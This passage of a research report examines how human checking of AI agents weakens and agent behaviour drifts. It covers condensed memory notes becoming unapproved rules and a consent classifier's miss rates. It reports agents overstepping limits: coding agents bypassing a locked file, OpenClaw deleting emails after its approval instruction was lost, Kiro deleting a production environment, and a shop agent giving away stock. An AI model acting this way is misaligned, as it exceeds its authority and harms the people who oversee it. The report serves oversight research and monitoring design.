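|---|---|
| 1 | A café that orders every month pays eight days late for the first time. The agent waives the €40 fee. |
| 1 | The agent saves a note: "Waived €40 fee for café. Monthly customer, eight days late, first time." |
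| 5 | The software condenses the agent's notes. This one becomes: "Regular customers: waive late fees." |
| 9 | A restaurant chain pays 60 days late, for the third time. The agent finds the note and waives a €900 fee. |
| 14 | A new clerk asks about the firm's credit terms. The agent replies that regular customers don't pay late fees. |

The guess in week 1 was reasonable, and the manager would probably have approved it, so the wholesaler could have checked every payment and waived fee that week without finding anything wrong. The problem began when the software condensed the note and dropped the facts that justified the decision: the fee was small, the delay was short, and the café had not paid late before. By week 14, the clerk had no reason to suspect that the rule began as a guess about one café.

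*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes in general terms how a stored memory can gradually move away from what happened, because each round of summarising loses some information. For example, a preference can become stronger or weaker each time an agent summarises it.

The experiments support separate steps of this sequence. Salle and colleagues show that summaries often lose limits, and the memory studies show that agents reuse what they have stored. None of the experiments tracks a single vague instruction until it becomes a de facto rule, so there is no good estimate of how often the whole sequence occurs.

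If the agent can edit its own standing instructions, it may add the condensed note to them. The note would then be in the context at the start of every session, whether or not the agent looked for a precedent.

### One approval taken as permission for more

A person's approval can become a de facto rule. A manager who waives one late fee has decided about one customer, but software may treat the decision as evidence of what the manager would allow in general. Some tools do this by design. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes Janus, whose permission assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one.

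Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the clearest evidence that software can misjudge what a user has consented to, though the evidence concerns the classifier that approves the agent's actions, not the agent itself. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, and judges whether the user authorised the next action. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than the user intended, and the classifier approved about nine of them (17%).

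In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something else as the user's consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites a project's recorded history. The classifier treated the request as permission for the force-push. In other cases, the classifier relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

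More reasoning seems to have made these mistakes more common. The classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick filter, missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second, slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. It cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. More than half of the overreaching actions that got through were therefore ones that the filter had flagged and the second stage released.

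With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected only cases in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. If employees tend to overlook actions that resemble ones they have already approved, the sample contains too few such actions.

Arike and colleagues' evidence that agents copy patterns makes it plausible that an agent would treat an earlier approval as a precedent. But they did not test approvals, and the 17% figure doesn't measure how often this happens.

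In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another AI system play the user from there. In one scenario, this simulated user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. Kimi K3 mistook the questions for instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested.

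In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a locked file, and all three models sometimes bypassed the lock. After Lim and Neo added a written prohibition to the standing instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer did so, but Kimi K3 still did. An explicit rule can therefore work well, but its effect depends on the model. These tests used realistic histories, but each lasted at most three exchanges after the cut, so they show how an agent behaves late in a session but not whether its behaviour has changed.

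### Changes between model versions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The code itself had not necessarily got worse, but the change would still have caused problems for a company that fed the answers straight into other software.

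Later comparisons include long tasks, and newer models often do better. The results from Menon and colleagues show this for goal drift, and GPT-5.4's summaries lost fewer rules than those of GPT-5.3-Codex. (The two models also differ in how much context they can hold, so this isn't a clean comparison of one version with the next.)

A model update can still cause problems in a setup that worked before. Some software deletes an agent's earlier reasoning before summarising its work. Salle and colleagues found that this did not lower GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research, but it cut GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. Testing the setting only on the older model would not have revealed this drop. Changing only the model that writes the summaries could also affect how well an agent follows rules, as it did when DeepSeek's summaries replaced GLM-5.1's.

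A better model does not necessarily remove old habits either. After an update, the wholesaler's new model would still have the old model's log, which contains the nine pairs of split invoices. The closest tests are Menon and colleagues' takeover experiments, in which several models that behaved well from a fresh start went wrong when they continued another model's work. None of these studies follows a working agent, with its own accumulated notes, through a vendor's update.

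It is less clear whether newer models ask for clarification more often, because Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's questions compare simple and complex tasks, not older and newer models.

### Nobody has tested both halves together

None of these experiments gradually reduces human checking and measures how the agent's behaviour changes as a result. The experiments on people measure only how well they catch errors, and those on agents vary the instructions, context or memory, usually with a scripted user or no user. Wang and colleagues, who also reviewed tests of agent safety in their study of incidents, point out that these tests fix the user's role, so they never vary how much the user knows or when the user could intervene.

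Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, come closest to testing how agents' behaviour shifts over long use. They gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often the agents did something the user had not authorised. Claude Code did so in 17.1% of runs when the instructions did not state what the user had authorised, and in none when they did.

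Agents also overstepped more often in products that gave them more latitude. In three products that let agents act freely, the rate was between 5.4% and 27.7%, depending on the model. In OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, it was between 0.2% and 4.5%. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product that ran it. The products differ in other ways, so latitude may not explain all of the difference. Each run was also a separate job, so the study can't show whether agents overstep more after weeks of light checking.

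A direct test could give identical agents the same stream of vague instructions for several weeks and let them keep their notes. People would check all of one group's work, a tenth of another's and none of a third's, and correct any mistakes they found. The researchers would then give every agent the same new cases and compare what it did with what the person in charge had wanted. If the agents that were checked less followed more rules that nobody had chosen, reduced checking would be the likely cause. If all three groups did equally well, the feedback loop would be weaker than expected, at least for those models and tasks.

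## Incidents involving relaxed supervision or widened authority

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best place to look for the whole loop is real failures in which a person supervised a working system over time. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University assembled the largest collection. They began with 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, two public repositories that summarise press reports of AI failures. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After they removed duplicates, 950 candidates remained.

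They then compared each candidate with its news reports and removed 255, leaving 695. Of those removed, 135 did not involve a real agent, 52 had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 had not arisen between an agent and the people dealing with it. The researchers also examined 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, so the 695 are probably about three-quarters of those in the repositories.

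Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.95, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They read the press reports in much the same way, but their agreement doesn't correct for anything the reports left out.

Three of the study's twelve categories cover problems that develop over time.

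| Category | Incidents | User took part at each step | Agent took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

(One incident can belong to several categories, so the rows may overlap.)

Few of these incidents involve people who checked an agent less because it had performed well. The drift category includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from its users within sixteen hours of its release in 2016. Most of the dependency cases involve emotional attachment, often to companion chatbots. Only five involve agents that took the lead, and the danger in those cases is that people rely on the agent's judgement or stop supervising it.

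The counts also can't be turned into rates, since nobody knows how many agents people were using, or for how long. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of the categories, because the press may favour stories about severe harm and consumer products. Neither repository records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone had to approve them. Only accounts of individual cases can show whether checking had weakened before a failure, and four of the 695 cases have unusually good accounts.

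### Seven touches of the steering wheel

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and at a set speed while he remained responsible for watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), describes in detail how he supervised the system on that trip.

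The car monitored its driver by sensing force on the steering wheel. During the 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip that Autopilot was on, it detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which progressed to a chime. The matching numbers suggest that he touched the wheel for a few seconds when warned and then let go. These touches were enough to keep the car from sounding its second, louder chime. People who click "approve" just to dismiss a permission prompt are doing much the same thing.

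A driver can watch the road without holding the wheel, and the NTSB called steering-wheel force a poor measure of attention. The end of the trip is better evidence of whether the Tesla's driver was paying attention. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, but he neither braked nor steered. His last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, nearly two minutes and more than two miles before the crash.

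It is harder to show that Autopilot's good record had made the driver inattentive. He bought the car new in 2015 and, according to Popular Science's *Tesla's fatal crash can't be blamed on software errors*, recorded several videos praising it and Autopilot. Wang and colleagues describe his reliance as a habit built over months. The NTSB also found that he relied too much on the automation, but it could not determine why he was inattentive. Tesla gave the agency only 42 hours of driving data, which can't show whether he had watched more carefully in his first weeks with Autopilot. He also had eight speeding violations from the five years before the crash, so he may have tolerated more risk than most drivers.

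According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the car let the driver use it on a road where trucks could turn across his path. The car had allowed this from the start, because Tesla left it to drivers to follow the manual. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic and was not designed to. If the driver assumed that it could, he would not have learned otherwise from uneventful motorway trips, which involve no crossing traffic. Similarly, none of the wholesaler's 400 clean payments had included changed bank details.

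Any such assumption was the driver's. Autopilot did not interpret open-ended instructions, and there is no sign that its behaviour had changed, so the case concerns human supervision rather than drift in the system.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, and that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing the Tesla driver to disengage for long periods. In the September after the crash, Tesla changed the software so that three warnings would switch off the automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Under that rule, a driver who set off six chimes in 37 minutes would probably have lost the automatic steering well before the end of the trip. But drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were clear enough.

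### The inbox that was too big

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she let OpenClaw, an AI agent that people direct through chat messages, go through her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to."

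The same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the agent's context, and Yue says the instruction was lost in the process. The agent then started deleting emails. A screenshot shows her messages over three minutes, from "What's going on?" to "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent keeps running commands, one labelled "Nuclear option". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

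Yue's explanation is direct evidence for one link in the loop. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she called it a rookie mistake and said she "got overconfident" because the arrangement had worked on the test inbox "for weeks". The agent's success there led her to trust it with her real inbox.

But Yue still meant to approve every deletion. Her mistake was to rely on the agent to keep asking. The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the agent's context, so it disappeared when the agent lost that sentence. The weeks of success were evidence about this risk only if the test inbox had also been large enough to trigger compaction.

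Yue's diagnosis of compaction is unconfirmed, because the screenshot shows the deletions but not the summary the agent was working from. It is plausible, since agents in a laboratory test with a very similar instruction deleted emails only after compaction. A conflicting instruction may also have been the cause. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something.

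Poor interface design helps explain why the deletions continued. Yue sent her orders to stop through the same chat as her ordinary requests, and they had no effect. Wang and colleagues classify the case as a failed intervention and observe that users in such incidents generally regained control another way, such as through a second device.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails. Yue noticed within minutes, so no de facto rule had time to form. The agent apologised and said it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval before acting. The rule may not help much, because after compaction Chen's agents broke rules in saved memory too.

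### An agent with an engineer's access

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that it was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Standard's summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Gizmodo adds that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

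Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said that an engineer's role was misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The failure affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In both, the engineer's role had more access than it should have. The Financial Times also reports that Kiro used that access to delete the environment, which Amazon's statement does not mention. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer fixing a bug might not have done so, and if so, the agent's poor judgement was also a cause.

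Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user configures it otherwise. If that feature was working, either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had told Kiro not to ask. An approval would suggest weak verification, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. A changed setting would resemble the broad standing rules that many Claude Code users have written. The public accounts don't show which happened, and AWS never released its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

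None of these accounts describes anyone relaxing supervision after a run of good work by Kiro. The requirement for two approvals may have been as strict as ever for everyone else, but it did not stop Kiro. Such a requirement has little value if an agent can act with the authority of someone exempt from it. As Wang and colleagues put it, Kiro had inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions.

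Bad access settings are therefore the best-supported explanation. Amazon's remedy fits it, since AWS now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production systems, the live ones that customers use. The Kiro case is good evidence that an agent can gain more authority than anyone meant to give it, but not that success made people careless.

### The shop that gave away its stock

The fourth case began as an experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, Anthropic employees who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

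Customers talked the agent into issuing discount codes. It then let many other people use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted them, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent called this "an excellent point" and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

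Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a de facto rule. A concession to one customer became grounds for concessions to others, and a correction did not last. The agent kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context, and Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems. Anthropic does not say whether the discounts returned because the agent had lost its new policy or because customers had persuaded it again.

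In a second phase, described in another report, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models and added a second agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop just as much. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, as Ghanem warned. Making the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding the manager.

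The shop began to make money, partly because its customers had changed. Employees grew tired of pressing for deals, and attempts to trick the agent became less frequent. Anthropic writes that an AI-run shop in the office had "started to become surprisingly normal". Employees had been testing the agent as well as buying from it, so fewer attempts meant fewer chances to discover a weakness, just as fewer checks did at the wholesaler.

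Anthropic then invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to try. Their machine opened in mid-November 2025, and the business was bankrupt after three weeks, according to the newspaper's article, republished by To Vima. Within days of the opening, the agent had given away nearly all its stock. The giveaways included a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", according to a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*.

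Wang and colleagues classify the newsroom case as drift and describe an agent that gradually moved away from its profit goal. Some of the details look more abrupt. According to the article, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), one journalist told the agent that it was breaking a clearly invented newspaper rule and demanded that it stop charging. The agent then set every price to zero. If it would have believed this lie on its first day, it was vulnerable from the start and had not drifted. Sending the same message to a fresh copy of the agent would test this.

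Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them too eager to please customers. That weakness would have been present from the start, so model error is a strong alternative explanation to drift. Relaxed supervision explains little here, because no person was approving the agent's prices to begin with. The customers were also unusual, since they were allowed to cheat and found it entertaining.

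Newer models may do better. By June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs was saying that AI was "zero years away" from running a vending business, but that a hundred requests at once could still overwhelm an agent (Fortune, 2026).

### No case contains the whole loop

The table compares what the accounts establish about each link.

| | Tesla | OpenClaw | Kiro | Vending agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
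| Did success increase trust? | Probably | Yes, by the user's own account | Not reported | Not reported |
| Did people then check less? | Unknown | Not by choice; the agent stopped asking | Not reported | Employees tested it less, partly from boredom |
| Did the system gain latitude? | No, it had it from the start | Yes, with access to the real inbox | Yes, through the engineer's role | No, it set prices from the start |
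| Did its behaviour change? | No sign of it | Yes, within one session | No sign of it | Disputed |
| Did an unapproved interpretation become a practice? | Not the system's | No | No | Partly, with discounts |

Every link except the second has at least some support. There is no record of someone checking an agent closely, seeing it do well, and then checking less while a bad interpretation took hold. Yue's overconfidence and the vending agent's discounts happened to different people using different agents, and neither caused the other, so they can't be combined as evidence of a complete loop.

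The cases also suggest different remedies. A better way of measuring attention might have helped the Tesla driver, while Yue needed an approval requirement that the agent could not lose and a working stop button. At AWS, narrower permissions would have been enough, however carefully the engineer checked. Calling all four "complacency" would hide these differences and put too much blame on the people involved.

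All four failures were also easy to notice. A car crashed, an inbox emptied on screen, a service went down and a shop gave away a games console. None of the accounts describes a routine check finding the problem first.

### Failures that never become incidents

Incident reports cannot show how often people check less and nothing goes wrong. Wang and colleagues excluded cases without a failure or harm, which is sensible in a study of failures but leaves nothing to compare the failures with. If weak checking preceded 90% of incidents but was also present in 90% of the deployments that went well, the figure would not be evidence that weak checking caused the incidents.

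The NTSB faced the same difficulty with cars. It concluded that nobody could determine how automated driving affected safety without reliable figures for the miles driven with the automation on, and it recommended that manufacturers report them. The equivalent for AI agents would be the number of tasks they complete, broken down by how closely someone checked the work. The 695 incidents cover only cases of harm, so researchers would also need these task counts to compare the rates of harm under close and light checking.

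Slow drift is even less likely to appear in the record. Wang and colleagues classify 152 incidents as errors that nobody noticed before they affected later work or other people. In one, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a security check that let in the people it should have kept out, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. But all 152 are in the repositories because someone eventually noticed them. When an interpretation slowly becomes normal and everyone comes to share it, there is no obvious moment when anyone would report it.

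Even when a company notices a problem, its account can change before outsiders see it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later series of failures. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a staff meeting to discuss the failures. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The public record does not show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing detail.

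The wholesaler's nine pairs of split invoices would not appear in either repository. The ovens arrived and the suppliers got their money, so no one at the firm knows there is anything to report.

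## Detecting weaker checking and changed behaviour

To find the split invoices, the wholesaler has to look for problems that nobody has reported. It needs to measure the clerk's checking and the agent's behaviour separately, because either can go wrong while the other seems fine. The clerk might catch every forged bank-change notice that a manager plants as a test, yet pass split invoices because everyone at the firm considers them normal. Or the agent might handle every test case as it did in its first week, while the clerk has stopped opening payments. The clerk would then miss any mistake the agent made on a case the tests didn't cover.

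### Signs that checking has weakened

The easiest measures to collect come from records the firm already keeps. The software could estimate the check rate by counting the payments for which the clerk opened the matching order. This gives an upper limit, since a clerk can open an order without reading it. No single check rate suits every system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

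Yu and colleagues suggest that someone take a second look whenever a reviewer approves a long run of work without objecting. The length that should prompt this depends on the error rate. If an agent gets 2% of payments wrong, a clerk who misses nothing has only a 5% chance of approving 150 in a row. If it gets 0.2% wrong, the chance is 74%, so the same streak is very little evidence of poor checking.

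The number of comments per review and the share of checks that change the outcome can fall because reviewers have become careless or because the work has improved. Recording when errors come to light is more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies take random samples of AI-produced work and note whether people found each error during review, after review but before use, or only after use. If reviewers used to find eight of every ten errors that eventually surfaced and now find four, better work is a poor explanation, because it should reduce early and late discoveries alike. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the errors may have become harder to spot. The measure is slow and omits errors that nobody ever discovers. Chan and colleagues also rate it as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

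A check can also catch a problem too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies time each stage between an agent's action and the remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the company recorded only whether someone looked and how soon, the record would omit that delay and the response would look nearly perfect.

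### What reviewers' language reveals

The way reviewers write may not give a firm an earlier sign of weaker checking. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments by the GitHub reviewers whose approval rates had risen with experience. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often a comment named particular code or files, and how often it asked a question or proposed a change. None of the four measures declined significantly. For example, 73% of comments from the first tenth of reviewers' experience asked a question or proposed a change, compared with 71% from the last tenth. The longer comments, taken alone, showed no decline either.

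The researchers then used sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. By this measure, a reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain. But reviewers changed in different directions, so the changes cancelled out when averaged across reviewers.

Yu, Liu and Zhang trained a small classifier on these differences. It saw five consecutive comments and had to decide whether they came from the early or the late half of that reviewer's comments. Its F1 score was 0.74. F1 combines precision, the share of groups labelled "late" that really were late, with recall, the share of late groups that the classifier labelled "late":

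*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The classifier's precision was 64% and its recall 88%. But 55% of the groups were late, so a program that always answered "late" would have a precision of 55%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.71. That score is so high because F1 does not count correctly identified early comments.

As an alarm, the classifier would go off far too often, because it wrongly labelled about 62% of the early groups "late". Suppose one reviewer in ten had become careless, and the classifier could tell careless reviewers from careful ones as well as it tells late comments from early ones. It would flag about 65 of every 100 reviewers, but only nine of those would be careless.

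Even that reading is too favourable, because "late" describes only a comment's position in the record. A reviewer who moved to a different part of the project might write different comments while being just as careful. A reviewer who approves everything without commenting leaves nothing to analyse.

The language of review comments also seems to change too late to give early warning to a firm that can already see its approval rates. Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how often comments named specific code, but there was little evidence of the reverse. The analysis used averages over fifty stages of experience, so this order describes the group and may not hold for any particular reviewer.

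### How to plant errors

Planted errors test attention more directly, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Airports have long used software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, someone searches the bag. The software records every hit and miss, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores are too low.

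The wholesaler could copy a real payment, change the account number, and put the copy in the clerk's queue. The software would have to block the copy whatever the clerk decided, then reveal the answer and make sure the original still got its own check. Some planted errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Some were made by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated a key measure. The wholesaler could similarly plant an invoice with no matching order.

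The results also help the firm interpret the errors found in real payments. If the clerk finds errors in 2% of the payments checked but catches only a third of the planted errors, the agent's true error rate is probably closer to 6%.

Scoring a checker reliably requires many planted errors. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They needed about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year.

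The wholesaler cannot come close to this. Its clerk now checks about seven payments a week, so even if one in twenty contained a planted error, reaching 100 planted errors would take more than five years. After 20 planted errors, a clerk who had caught 16 might have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. The firm could learn that its clerk misses nearly everything, but not whether the clerk is slightly worse than last year. By contrast, Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands measured the group well but revealed almost nothing about any one tester.

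### How planted errors mislead

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, auditors also tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who found 79% of these and a larger share of the projected items. Screeners who scored well on projections also did better in the smuggling tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people, but less so for estimating how many real weapons get through.

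Some planted errors are easy to recognise as planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. Their ratings suggested that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might then learn to look for bad image editing instead of weapons. Similarly, a clerk could learn that all the planted invoices arrive on Monday mornings.

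People may also come to recognise particular examples. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had seen the same pictures too often. They also warn that if nearly every weapon a screener meets is a projection, the screener may take the message that an image contains no projection as confirmation that the bag is safe. Similarly, a clerk who questions a payment and learns that it isn't a test still has to find out whether it is a fraud.

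Finally, the firm should count how many good payments the clerk rejects, because the number of bad payments the clerk catches doesn't measure judgement on its own. The airport study had no usable figures for false alarms, and the test of AI reviewers did not measure them.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a hidden way into a program, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They point out that American clinical laboratories already have to process test samples without being told the correct results. They found no public test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag, although outside researchers have tested some of the monitors. They expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect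 a test.

### Rerunning the same tasks

The wholesaler can also test the agent directly by giving it the same tasks every month and comparing the results. It might assemble forty invoices, including a split one and one with new bank details, and have a manager write down the right action for each before the agent sees any of them. Each invoice needs several runs because language models can answer the same question differently. If the agent referred the split invoice to the clerk in all ten runs in March but in only two of ten in June, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, so even a small test can reveal a large change in how the agent handles one kind of case.

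The test has to include the agent's log. A fresh copy without the log would show only whether the model had changed, and might refer every split invoice to the clerk while the working agent went on paying them. Running the agent both with and without the log would show whether the log was the cause. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a more detailed version of this test, which looks for changes that stored memory causes in an agent's next action, such as a different tool, a different destination for data, or steps in a different order. It then checks whether those changes affect security or the finished task, since many don't. After the test, the wholesaler should delete whatever the test copy recorded, or the test invoices could become precedents.

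An agent's results can stay the same while its reasons change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always approves 73% of credit applications but has begun approving them on different grounds, which a fraudster could exploit. The paper proposes also tracking the agent's written reasoning, but acknowledges that this may not reflect how the agent decides. Adding test cases on which the old and new grounds lead to different decisions would be safer, though someone has to think of those cases first.

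A fixed set of tasks also goes out of date. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of a prediction system at the grocery service Instacart fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought. A test made from the previous year's orders would presumably not have shown the drop.

### Random audits

Audits of current work avoid this problem. An auditor picks payments at random, examines each one thoroughly, and counts the errors. The number of payments the auditor needs to examine depends on how small a change the firm wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong.

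Suppose the agent's error rate was 2% when the firm approved it, and the firm wants to know if it has reached 6%. A one-sided 5% test looks only for a rise, and gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the rate is still 2%. With 80% power, it detects a true rate of 6% four times out of five. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the American standards institute, gives

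*n = ((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.02))² ≈ 116 audits*

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula is an approximation, and it slightly underestimates the number of audits needed here because errors come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives 131 audits, with an alarm if six or more find an error.

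The wholesaler would complete 116 audits in less than two weeks if it checked every payment, but it needs about 17 weeks when it checks one in ten. If the error rate had already reached 6%, the agent would get about 70 payments wrong in those 17 weeks, and the auditors would check about seven of them.

The formula assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of errors, they will see a rise from 1.2% to 3.6%, which takes about 196 audits to detect. That figure assumes that their catch rate stays the same, so the auditors need testing with planted errors too.

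### Keeping a running score

Checking the results every week and stopping as soon as they seem bad would push the total chance of a false alarm well above 5%, because each check is another chance for one. A cumulative-sum chart is designed for continuous use. It keeps one score, which rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct output. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) uses such charts to watch for worsening results in hospitals.

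The size of each step is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability at a 6% error rate and its probability at 2%. An error is three times as likely at 6%, so it adds ln(3), or 1.10. A correct payment is slightly less likely at 6% (0.94 compared with 0.98), so it subtracts 0.042. About 26 correct payments therefore offset one error.

The score never goes below zero. According to *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, this lets the chart detect a decline quickly even after a long run of good results. Without that floor, the wholesaler's first 400 clean payments would have taken the score to almost −17, and it would have taken about 15 errors to bring it back to zero.

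The firm raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3, three errors trigger an alarm if no more than seven correct payments fall between the first and the last. With a higher threshold, the firm gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

| Alarm threshold | Average wait for a false alarm if errors stay at 2% | Average delay if errors rise to 6% |
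|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 370 audits (1 year) | about 55 audits (8 weeks) |
| 3 | about 1,330 audits (4 years) | about 92 audits (14 weeks) |
| 4 | about 4,100 audits (12 years) | about 130 audits (19 weeks) |

(The times assume that the wholesaler audits one payment in ten. The delays assume that the score is at zero when the error rate rises.)

Over twelve years, a threshold of 2 would cause about twelve false alarms, compared with one at a threshold of 4. But at the higher threshold, the agent would make about 45 more wrong payments before anyone noticed a rise to 6%. If investigating a false alarm takes a morning and a wrong payment can cost thousands of euros, the lower threshold is better. A firm that had to shut down its business to investigate might prefer the higher one. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to start dismissing alarms, as they do permission prompts.

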